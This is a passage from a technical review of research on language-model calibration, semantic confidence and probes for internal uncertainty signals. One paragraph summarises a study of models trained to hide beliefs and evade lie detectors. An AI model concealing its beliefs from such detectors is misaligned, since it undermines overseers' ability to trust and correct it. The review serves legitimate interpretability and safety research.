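| Instruction-tuned, sentence | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Instruction-tuned, chain-of-thought | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

An error of 0.94 means that the model gave almost the same answer every time and was almost always wrong. The forced format may explain part of this. Qwen models often started to reason even when prompted for a single word, and the researchers discarded short-answer responses that ran too long.

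One comparison tested the base model Mistral-7B and two post-trained versions of it. One version had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers and still uses log loss. The other had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the responses that raters preferred over those they rejected. The model trained with preference optimization was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This agrees with the theory, which predicts calibration only for models trained on a proper loss, though a single family of models is a small sample.

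Other researchers report the same general pattern. *BaseCal* (2026) associates post-training with overconfidence and plots calibration on TriviaQA for successive checkpoints of the Olmo 2 model. *SupportCal* (2026) describes base models as generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the pattern were known before they formulated their theory, so explaining those parts is weaker evidence for the theory than new predictions would have been.

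### Why chain-of-thought breaks the pattern

On the same questions, the base models in the table had errors of 0.02 or 0.03 when they answered directly and at least 0.20 when they reasoned first. Neither the subject of the questions nor post-training can explain this difference.

With chain-of-thought, the base models were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 samples. If 60 percent of the samples end in the correct number and the rest end in various wrong numbers, the semantic confidence is 0.6, while the accuracy of the top answer is close to 1.

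A model could lower its loss by raising the share of the most common answer. To do so, it would have to favour the words most likely to lead to that answer, from the first line of reasoning onward. That requires $g_i$, the chance of reaching that answer from each possible continuation. On a hard problem, the model can't estimate $g_i$ without solving the problem first, and the reasoning is useful because it produces an answer that wasn't available at the start. Nakkiran and colleagues write in the conference version of their paper that models "cannot predict their final answers before completing their generation".

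A model's confidence before reasoning and its confidence afterward are different quantities. *CALIBER* (2026), a method for training models to report both, treats the first as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question and the second as an estimate of whether the answer it has written is correct. A model might judge its finished answer well without having had a good estimate at the start. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that the confidence of models trained by reinforcement learning became informative only after they had committed to a line of reasoning.

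The underconfidence may also have another cause. Cao and colleagues showed that a model's uncertainty rises as it continues its own text, and a long solution gives it many chances to sample an unlikely token and go wrong. The two explanations are compatible, since correcting the drift also requires predicting what will follow. But a chain-of-thought response differs from a direct answer in both length and foresight, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

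### Teaching a model to predict its own answers

A more direct test is whether a base model can learn to produce its distribution of final answers immediately. Nakkiran and colleagues ran this test on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the three response styles, for a total of 15 combinations. For each combination, they sampled 50 responses per question, extracted the final answers and trained a copy of the model to output these answers immediately. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. For chain-of-thought, the copy had to guess the answer that the reasoning would have reached, without writing out the reasoning.

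They scored each copy $p_\phi$ on 2,000 questions that they had kept out of training:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p_\phi(B(x,z) \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[H(\pi_x)\right].$$

The first term is the copy's log loss on the original model's answers. The second is the average semantic entropy of the original model, which is the lowest loss any predictor could achieve. A gap of zero would mean the copy had learned the answer distribution perfectly. The gap doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, so we can use the theory to predict which models will be calibrated without needing an answer key.

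Models whose answer distributions were easy to learn were also well calibrated. The gaps and calibration errors were both large only for chain-of-thought answers and for the smallest model answering in sentences. The theory predicts this correlation, but most of it comes from the contrast between chain-of-thought and direct answers, within one model family and one dataset. The smallest model is useful because it is the only case where direct answers were both hard to predict and poorly calibrated.

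The test shows that the model can learn to predict its answers with a little extra training, but not that the original model already computes the prediction. The added weights are few, so they presumably rely mostly on information the network already extracts from the question. Only reading the hidden states directly can show whether the estimate is there before this training.

*Semantic Self-Distillation* provides related evidence by predicting the spread of a model's answers from the prompt alone and using it to warn of hallucinations. For three of seven models, the predicted spread gave better warnings on one measure than the spread of answers actually sampled from the model.

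### Knowing one's own answers and knowing the truth

The theory requires a model to predict its own answers, which is a different skill from predicting the truth. A model might predict from a question about Australia's capital that it will say "Sydney" nine times in ten, yet have no indication that the capital is Canberra. The training text supplies the comparison with reality. If the model's favourite answer on such questions matches the text only half the time, log loss penalises the excess confidence, and the model can use its prediction of its own confidence to reduce that excess. Calibration therefore needs both self-prediction and a loss that compares the model's predictions with what people wrote.

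A post-trained model's answer distribution can be easy to predict before it writes without its confidence being accurate. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models given open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, settled on a single topic before they produced their first token. A distribution concentrated on one topic is presumably easy to predict, but nothing makes its confidence accurate once training no longer uses a proper loss, which is one that is minimized by giving the true probabilities.

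The theory doesn't predict whether a model will be calibrated if the model can't predict its own answers. Under Theorem 10, self-knowledge would make a correction easy, but the theorem doesn't rule out other ways to become calibrated. A model that had learned the distribution of text exactly would be calibrated under every grouping, even if nobody could find an explicit estimate of its confidence inside it. The observed calibration of base models is therefore consistent with an internal estimate but doesn't prove that one exists.

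A model that can predict itself in this sense may still be unable to describe itself when asked. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways on a set of evaluation questions. Even when the models saw the exact questions, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with their real behaviour. Another model, given a record of a model's past behaviour, predicted that behaviour better than the model itself did, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19. These questions were about behaviour in general, and the models had no training for the task, so the result doesn't contradict the LoRA test. It does suggest that a model can't readily put into words whatever it computes about its own answers.

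### Tests and objections from 2026

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) present the strongest apparent counterevidence in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They collected 685,000 long responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models and compared several measures of confidence. They found that only agreement among the final answers of repeated samples was well calibrated. This held for instruction-tuned and reasoning models that wrote out long solutions, the conditions in which Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration breaks down.

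Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately, ten times, and measured agreement about that option, whereas semantic confidence concerns only the most common answer. They also summarised the results partly by correlating confidence with accuracy across groups of answers. This correlation can be perfect even for a model that is 20 points underconfident at every level, so it can't rule out the kind of underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues saw on GSM8K, a dataset that both studies used. However, Müller and colleagues also inspected calibration plots, and their results make it unlikely that long reasoning always destroys semantic calibration. This is consistent with the theory, which makes no prediction about calibration in such cases. Müller and colleagues left base models out of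 this comparison because those models struggled with the long-form tasks, so the study doesn't test the central prediction about base models that answer directly.

Calibration also depends on the sampling temperature. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of using a fixed temperature to measure semantic uncertainty. Log loss trains the distribution at temperature 1, the setting Nakkiran and colleagues used. If a one-token answer has a probability of 70 percent against a single alternative, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises that probability to about 84 percent. The answer is no more likely to be correct, so a model calibrated at temperature 1 is overconfident at 0.5.

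*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, July 2026) raises a more basic objection to reading grouped probabilities as beliefs about the world. In Dixon's medical example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. An equivalent prompt changes these to 0.20 and 0.40. Grouping the two phrases gives 0.60 both times, so the change in wording no longer affects the result. But the correct probability that the patient needs urgent care, given the evidence, might be 0.51. Dixon argues that researchers need to fit a calibration map on separate cases before treating the grouped figure as an estimate of that probability.

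Dixon's standard is stricter than semantic calibration, which concerns only averages over many questions. A model could be semantically calibrated while being too confident about some patients and not confident enough about others. Dixon tested two models on financial text and on simulations where he could calculate the exact probabilities. Grouped phrase probabilities worked better than the numerical confidence the models printed, and after calibration the grouped probabilities recovered the correct ones on new cases. They were largely stable when he paraphrased the prompt, but they still changed with the order of the evidence. This shows that an answer distribution depends on the particular prompt, so even a perfect internal prediction of that distribution would include the effects of how someone arranged the question. His experiments don't test how pretraining produces calibration.

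## From output probabilities to hidden states

Whether a base model's hidden states already contain an estimate of its confidence depends on what would count as finding one there. "The model represents its uncertainty" can mean any of the following:

- The last hidden state determines the next-token distribution, so anyone can calculate from it how spread out that distribution is.
- Before the answer begins, the hidden states contain a separate variable for how uncertain the answer is, and a simple probe can read it.
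- This variable tracks whether the model lacks the fact, and it ignores how many ways there are to word the answer.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it, and the evidence for each is different.

### What the output layer guarantees

In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, the prediction for the next token depends only on the last layer's vector at the last position, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out. In the usual design, the network compares this hidden state $h$ with a stored vector $w_i$ for every token $i$ and normalises the results:

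$$\hat p(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h}}.$$

Anyone who has $h$ and the stored vectors can compute the whole distribution and its entropy. This is true of every such model, even one with random weights, so it is not evidence about what pretraining does.

Next-token entropy also covers only one token. After "Adam Tauman Kalai was born", a model may put nearly all its probability on "on". The entropy is then close to zero, even though the model cannot predict the date that follows. If a probe at that position can predict that the date will be wrong, it is using information other than the spread of the next-token distribution.

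### Why a good predictor needs beliefs about hidden causes

One reason to expect such an early variable is that a model may need to anticipate its own answer. The theory of optimal prediction gives another reason, which doesn't involve answers or calibration. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer sees only the tokens, so even one who knows the machine's rules perfectly still has to work out which state it is in.

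The observer's belief state $\eta$ is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. Let $T^{(x)}$ be the table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the machine, when in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After each new token, Bayes' rule gives the updated belief

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

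One of their examples is a machine that emits a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin flip, and repeats. Suppose an observer who doesn't know the machine's position in the cycle sees "01". The 0 can't have been a coin flip, because a fixed 0 always follows the flip. So the next token must be a coin flip, and the observer gives 0 and 1 a probability of 50 percent each. Suppose the observer sees "10" instead. Either the 1 was fixed and the 0 was a flip, or the 1 was a flip and the 0 was fixed. The next token is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and the two cases are equally likely, so the forecast is again 50 percent each.

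The forecasts are the same for different reasons. After "01", the observer knows the position exactly, but the process generates the next token at random. After "10", the next token is already determined, but the observer lacks the information to tell which it is. The token after next will certainly be 0 in the first case and has a 75 percent chance of being 1 in the second. An observer who kept only the 50 percent forecast couldn't make these later predictions.

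Any difference between two possible futures may eventually affect a later prediction, so training on single tokens can reward a network for representing more than the next token. In the formal version, given in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), the belief states of a process match those of the unique smallest optimal predictor unless the description of the process is redundant. The paper also extends the theory to interacting agents.

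A recurrent network carries everything forward in one state, and a theorem from 2001 implies that it can reach the lowest possible loss only if that state contains this information. The implication is less direct for a transformer because it can look back at earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues test it as a hypothesis.

### Belief states in trained networks

They trained small transformers, with four layers and 64-dimensional hidden states, on next-token prediction alone. One source of data, Mess3, has three hidden states and three letters. Its transition tables imply that at each step it stays in the same state 90 percent of the time and emits the letter associated with the resulting state 85 percent of the time. The researchers calculated the ideal belief state for every possible input and fitted a linear map from the network's hidden states to these belief states.

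Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The ideal beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal inside it, and the linear map recovered the same fractal from the trained network. The fractal emerged gradually during training. When the researchers fitted the map on 20 percent of the data, the fractal still appeared on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, which shows that the method doesn't produce fractals from arbitrary data.

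In Mess3, different beliefs lead to different next-token forecasts, so it can't show that the network represents more than its forecast. A second process, Random-Random-XOR, emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast. The distances between the network's representations matched those between the ideal beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and those between the next-token forecasts poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network therefore distinguished between situations even when its next-token forecasts for them were the same.

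This is good evidence that next-token training can produce a variable beyond the output distribution. But for the second process, no single layer represented the beliefs well, and the pattern appeared only when the researchers joined the hidden states of all layers. A hand-built transformer also solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so low loss doesn't require a linear code.

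Later work explains part of the mechanism. Exact updating goes token by token, while a transformer's attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier positions, handles them in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that in networks trained on Mess3, attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier token:

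$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\left[\Pr(S_d \mid Z_s = z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\right].$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$, and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. The sum ignores interactions between tokens, so its pattern differs from that of the ideal beliefs. The layer after attention then transforms the sum into something close to the ideal beliefs.

The evidence from a full-size language model is much thinner than the evidence from these tiny networks. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, for groups of features that might jointly encode probabilities over three or more states. In 5 of the 13 candidate groups, the features together predicted the next token significantly better than the best single feature did. None of 3 randomly assembled groups showed this advantage. Only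 one of the five also had a convincing effect when Levinson pushed the hidden states along it, with a score of 0.419 compared with up to 0.358 for the random groups. That group seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The 13 candidates concerned grammar and style, so even a firm result would not have shown that the model represents uncertainty about facts.

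### From hidden states of a process to missing facts

The belief-state argument has a more basic gap when applied to facts, because its ideal observer knows the rules of the process and is unsure only about the current state. A fixed fact such as Kalai's birthday belongs to the rules, so an ideal predictor of human text would give the date. A real model can't, because the date wasn't in its training data. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that language models aren't optimal predictors and leave open how this affects the models' belief states.

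We can partly close the gap by treating each unfamiliar person as a new draw from a population. The person's birthday is then a hidden cause of the text, and a good predictor should hold a distribution over possible birthdays until the text reveals the actual one. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) gives a related reason to expect this. When training sequences come from many different sources, a model can predict them well only by adapting to the source as it reads. Neither argument explains how the model would recognise that a name is unfamiliar.

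### One variable for many facts

Recognising an unfamiliar name would help a model with many predictions. For example, an obituary might give an unknown person's birthday, birthplace and employer. If the model puts half its probability on a wrong guess each time, the excess loss across the three facts is about 2 nats. A single internal variable meaning "unfamiliar person" could flatten all three predictions and avoid this loss.

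The model could also learn a separate detector for each kind of fact, but each detector would learn only from its own examples, and each kind of fact may be too rare on its own for training to allocate much of the model's capacity to it. A shared variable would receive a training signal from every fact about every unfamiliar person.

The same reasoning favours a variable that affects the model's probabilities for dates but not for wordings. Whether a writer puts the day or the month first has little to do with how well the model knows the person. A variable that flattened the distribution over word orders as well as the one over dates would raise the loss, so training should separate uncertainty about the date from uncertainty about the wording.

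This economy argument is an inference from how log loss works and has not been established for large models, though some experiments on small ones give it some support. In Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), *Transformers learn factored representations*, the training data combined five independent hidden processes into one stream of tokens. Representing every combination of their states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. In the trained networks, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in hidden states, and even networks with up to 480 dimensions tended to track the processes separately. When noise linked the processes, separate tracking lost information, but the networks still adopted it early in training and added dimensions only later. Shai and colleagues expect "extreme pressure" towards such compact representations in the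 largest models.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, study something closer to a variable that serves many predictions. They trained 45 transformers with about 4,000 parameters each on groups of three tokens. One token showed the value of a cause, plus or minus, and the other two showed effects that each matched it with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. Each context had its own tokens, which appeared in random order. Under exact Bayesian inference, each effect shifts the log-odds of the cause by $\ln(p/(1-p))$ toward the value it matches. With $p = 0.8$, two effects that agree raise the probability of that value from 50 to 94 percent, and two that disagree cancel out.

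In one context, the models got no training in inferring the cause from both effects. They still made a reasonable inference, with an error about ten times larger than average but far below that of a random baseline. Internally, tokens from different contexts shared a direction for plus and minus, and attention combined them into one coordinate for the cause. The networks had therefore learned a way of counting evidence that also worked in a case they weren't trained on. But the coordinate tracks evidence in the current text, while a variable marking a person as unfamiliar would have to track what the network failed to learn in training.

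A single "unfamiliar" variable for each person may also be too coarse. A model may have learned someone's employer from dozens of pages but never seen their birthday, and then no single setting of the variable gives good predictions for both facts. Log loss rewards a finer distinction, but only in proportion to how often such cases occur.

### Objections about text and truth

People who write down a birthday usually know it, so the loss rewards a model for predicting what an informed writer would write. The model's own ignorance seems to play no part in this. Murray Shanahan made a more general version of this objection in 2022, writing that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction".

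In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. An investor may care only about her returns, but she needs accurate beliefs about companies to earn them. Similarly, telling true statements from false ones could help a model predict text, though they don't claim that it must. In some models of evolution, accurate perception brings no advantage, and in others it is better not to learn from the environment at all. They therefore consider whether language models have beliefs "largely an empirical matter".

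Writers generally know what they are writing about, so uncertainty about which date a writer will give is generally also uncertainty about the date itself. The two differ for common misconceptions, where we should expect hidden states to track what people say rather than what is true.

Training examples aren't labeled with whether the model knows the facts in them, but training doesn't need such labels because the correction depends on the model's own prediction. For the token that came next, the slope of the loss with respect to its score $w_i \cdot h$ is $\hat p_i - 1$. If the model already gave the right date a probability of 0.95, the slope is −0.05 and little changes. If it gave 1/365, the slope is nearly −1. The small networks that learned belief states were also trained without access to the hidden states of the process that generated their data.

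However, a model might learn to represent how obscure a subject is instead of how uncertain it is about the fact. Unusual names and minor publications often accompany facts the model hasn't learned, so representing obscurity would bring much of the same reduction in loss. It would fail for an obscure person whose birthday the model has learned. To distinguish the two representations, researchers would need to compare people who are equally obscure but differ in whether the model has learned the fact. They would also need to separate uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty about which wording comes next, as Ahdritz and colleagues try to do.

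### A flat prediction without "I don't know"

A model may also produce a spread-out distribution without having an internal variable that represents ignorance. Suppose a network's default prediction for a birthday is nearly flat, and a stored fact about a person raises the score of a single date. For an unfamiliar name, nothing raises any score, so the prediction stays nearly flat. Such a model could be well calibrated, even though its ignorance would be only the absence of a stored fact. A probe might still detect whether a fact is stored, but the category "unknown" might exist only in the probe.

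Levinstein and Herrmann compare probing to reversing the stock tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The resulting forecasts are excellent, but they are not the uncle's opinions. Similarly, a probe learns whatever function of the hidden states minimises its own loss, and the model may never use the information in that way.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which a representation can meet by degrees. The requirements cover representations of truth, including degrees of confidence, so they also apply to a signal of uncertainty.

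Accuracy means that the values read from the model are mostly right on questions where it should have true beliefs. For degrees of confidence, Levinstein and Herrmann suggest a proper score, perhaps with added claims that no model could know, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. High accuracy can still mislead, because other properties coincide with truth in any clean set of test sentences. Using LLaMA 30B, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained to classify statements as true or false. When they tested the probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of six did worse than chance. A probe that seems to detect truth could also be detecting what is commonly believed, and one that seems to detect missing knowledge could be detecting obscurity.

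Coherence means that the values roughly obey the rules of probability and don't change when someone rephrases a statement. Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes for coherence without labels, by requiring a statement and its negation to receive different probabilities that add up to one. In Levinstein and Herrmann's reconstruction, the probes met this requirement almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent, where 50 is the minimum possible. Most of the probes had learned which sentences contained a negation.

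The economy argument predicts that models should meet the third requirement, uniformity, which means that the same way of reading a model works across subjects. If one variable serves many facts, a probe fitted on birthdays should also work on employers. The evidence on truth is less encouraging, since Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative phrasings. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement, since a model could track truth in a piecemeal way that researchers would struggle to read.

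The last requirement, use, is that the model relies on the representation to decide what to output. Researchers can test this by altering the hidden state. If they turned on an unfamiliar-person variable while the model processed Einstein's name, its predictions for his birthday, birthplace and employer should all become flatter, but its preference between "14 March" and "March 14" as a format should stay the same. If the probe's reading changed but the predictions didn't, the model wasn't using what the probe had found.

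Current methods for reading a model's beliefs have trouble even when what it writes differs greatly from what it believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide beliefs that Cooney had verified in their written reasoning. The three detectors that used hidden states or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. The fourth, which used the written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs". Uncertainty may be easier to detect than a trained lie, but a probe for it needs the same checks.

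## Signals of uncertainty found inside pretrained models

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to predict, from a question alone, the probability that it will answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They gave the model an extra output, separate from the one that predicts tokens, and trained it on whether each of the model's own attempts at a question was right or wrong. Over many attempts, this output should approach the model's success rate on that question. At test time, they took its value at the last token of the question. They also trained models to write their confidence as a percentage, hoping this would work much better on unfamiliar kinds of questions, but found no large benefit.

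According to Ahdritz and colleagues, P(IK) was accurate on questions like those in training and remained useful on other kinds, especially in larger models. Because Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the model itself to make this prediction, their result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not whether its hidden states already contained that prediction after pretraining. Later experiments keep the pretrained weights fixed and train only a small probe.

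### Directions that predict errors

In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) probed six base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 16 datasets covering trivia, common sense, school science, word problems, programming and questions that call for a list of answers. They labeled each question by whether the model's most likely answer was right. They then fitted a linear probe at every layer to predict errors. Each probe's weights define a direction in the hidden state space, and the probe predicts an error when the hidden state lies far enough along it.

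The researchers fitted a separate direction for each dataset at each layer and tested it on held-out questions. The table gives the share of correct predictions at the best layer for four of the datasets, with the average over all 16. PopQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions test factual recall, and GSM8K contains math word problems.

| Base model | PopQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K | Average of 16 |
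|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

Most of these figures are well above 0.5, which Cohen and colleagues use as the chance level. That baseline is appropriate only if correct and incorrect answers are equally common. If a small model gets 85 percent of the PopQA questions wrong, always predicting an error would be accurate 85 percent of the time. Reporting only the best of many layers also tends to raise the figures. The comparison with chance doesn't show whether the hidden states predict errors better than the model's output probabilities would.

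Probes were usually most accurate on layers between halfway and three quarters of the way through the network. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, average accuracy was highest at layer 17. A probe on the last layer could succeed just by measuring how spread out the next-token distribution is, but a signal that is clearest in the middle layers is harder to explain that way.

Model size made little difference. In the Llama family, the average rose by only about one percentage point between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-14B has the highest average, but it belongs to a different family, so we can't attribute its lead to size. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly found that even small base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. A larger model may store many more facts without being better at distinguishing them from facts it hasn't stored.

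### Several directions instead of one

If a model used a single variable for "I lack this fact", a direction fitted to predict errors on one dataset should also predict them on others. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, most directions predicted errors well on their own dataset but performed close to chance elsewhere. Most pairs of directions were also nearly perpendicular. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models learn several types of uncertainty, and they suggest this may be one reason models hallucinate so often.

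The angles alone are weak evidence for this conclusion. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and a probe trained on limited data fits a lot of noise, so two probes for the same property could end up nearly at right angles. The failure to transfer is better evidence that the probes detect different things, but some of those things may not be uncertainty. On a set of word problems, a probe might detect a problem's length, which predicts errors there but not on trivia questions.

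Directions did transfer between similar tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, a direction fitted on any one of three sets of word problems helped predict errors on the other two. Directions also often transferred well among the datasets of factual questions, sometimes performing as well as or better than a direction fitted on the test dataset itself. This fits a more limited version of the economy argument, in which a model has one variable for recalling facts and others for different skills. Separate variables make sense because not knowing a birthday and making a mistake in arithmetic require different corrections to the model's predictions.

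Cohen and colleagues also asked three models whether they knew the answer to each question. The accuracy of these self-assessments correlated with probe accuracy, with coefficients between 0.38 and 0.45. If each dataset counts as one data point, there are only 16 points, and correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Most questions in these datasets have a definite answer, but ordinary text can often continue in several ways. A model can give a word a probability of 5 percent because it lacks the relevant fact, as with "Finland" in the sentence about Vänern, or because many other words would fit, as with "lakes" after "Sweden has beautiful". Ahdritz and colleagues tested whether hidden states distinguish these cases even when the output distribution is about equally spread out in both.

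The researchers needed labels for the two kinds of uncertainty, but nobody knows the true distribution of the next word, so they used a larger model from the same family as a stand-in. If LLaMA 7B spreads its probability over several countries when completing a sentence about where Vänern is, and LLaMA 65B puts nearly all of its probability on one, the smaller model's uncertainty probably comes from missing knowledge. If both models spread their probability over many words after "Sweden has beautiful", the text probably allows many next words. For the LLaMA models, the researchers used Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so that the larger model would be unlikely to have memorised them.

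The two models' uncertainties are strongly correlated, so a probe could do well by estimating only the smaller model's entropy. To prevent this, Ahdritz and colleagues kept only tokens for which the smaller model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They compared tokens where the larger model's entropy was close to zero with tokens where it was also between 2 and 3 bits. They made the two groups equal in size and matched them on the preceding token, because some tokens, such as a full stop, usually make the next word hard to predict.

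The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a method ranks a random token from one group above a random token from the other. A method with no information scores 0.5.

| Method | LLaMA 7B, labeled by 65B | Pythia 1.4B, labeled by 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model's own entropy | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Its entropy after retraining the output layer on the larger model's predictions | 0.66 | 0.75 |
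| Linear probe on Wikipedia | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Same probe on computer code | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Same probe on European Parliament proceedings | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Same probe on Stack Exchange posts | 0.88 | 0.80 |

For LLaMA 7B, the linear probe scored 0.39 higher than the model's own entropy. This means that the hidden states contain much more information about the kind of uncertainty than the total amount reveals. It doesn't mean that entropy is useless in general, because the narrow band keeps entropy's score low by design. The middle layers again worked best. An ensemble of 14 copies of LLaMA 7B, each with a separately fine-tuned output layer, reached only 0.60.

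The gap between the two groups also made the task easier. When Ahdritz and colleagues included tokens in between, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from the high 80s to about 75 percent. They say their probes still miss too many cases to be practical on realistic text, where the two kinds of token aren't balanced.

It's also unclear whether the probe detects that the model lacks a fact. The tokens on which the larger model was much more certain tended to be dates, people's names and technical terms. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting that a name or date comes next, because the experiment already ensures that the smaller model is unsure. The hidden states would then represent "only one answer fits here", and the researchers' selection of tokens would supply the rest of the inference. The probe's transfer to code makes it less likely to rely on simple cues from Wikipedia, but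 code also contains names that only one token can complete. Ahdritz and colleagues describe their result similarly, saying that models "know what is knowable".

### Giving the model a hint

The same paper includes a test that makes its predictions without a larger model. Suppose a model is uncertain what follows "Vänern is the largest lake in". The researchers give it the sentence completed with one of its own guesses, such as "Norway", then a marker that separates documents, and then the original prompt again. If the model has learned that only one answer is possible, but not which one, it should now give "Norway" a higher probability. Many words could follow "Sweden has beautiful landscapes", so when the same test is run on that prompt, the model should still give substantial probability to words other than the one it was shown. The test is repeated with several guesses, and the score is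 the lowest entropy among the resulting predictions.

In a simplified setting, a transformer with about 100 million parameters learned this behaviour. Each training question started with a marker that showed whether the answer was fixed or chosen at random each time. Before any hint, the model gave roughly even odds to the possible answers for both kinds of question. A hint changed its prediction only when the marker indicated a fixed answer.

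On Wikipedia text, this method reached an AUC of 0.68 to 0.71 with LLaMA 7B, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy alone. With LLaMA 30B, it reached only 0.61. With Pythia models of 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, it scored 0.53 or 0.54 and never clearly beat entropy. Ahdritz and colleagues note that Pythia models seem to repeat earlier text whatever the prompt. This copying may explain the low scores, so they don't show that the smaller models lack an internal signal. The linear probe's success on Pythia 1.4B makes it less likely that the whole family lacks one, although the smallest models still might.

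### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Probes show that information is present, but researchers need other methods to find out how a model uses it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for individual features that mark names as familiar or unfamiliar. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break each hidden state into a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, and researchers can see which texts activate it.

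They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They left out names in between. For every feature, they computed

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}},$$

where $f$ is the share of names in each group that activate the feature. To find a general feature, they took each one's lowest score among the four types of name and chose the feature for which this was highest. They did the same for known names, and excluded features that were often active on random text.

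The resulting features worked for all four types. One was active on LeBron James, the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another was active on an invented player, Wilson Brown, and on the invented titles "Turquoise Submarine" and *20 Angry Men*. The best features were in the middle layers, and Ferrando and colleagues found similar ones in Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles, and the known-name features less often.

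This is the closest match so far to the shared "unfamiliar" variable that the economy argument predicts. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so post-training didn't create the features. However, the labels don't separate lack of knowledge from obscurity. The unknown-name feature is also active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan", so it may respond to names that look new, regardless of which facts the model has stored. A feature for a whole name also can't show that the model has stored a person's employer but not their birthday.

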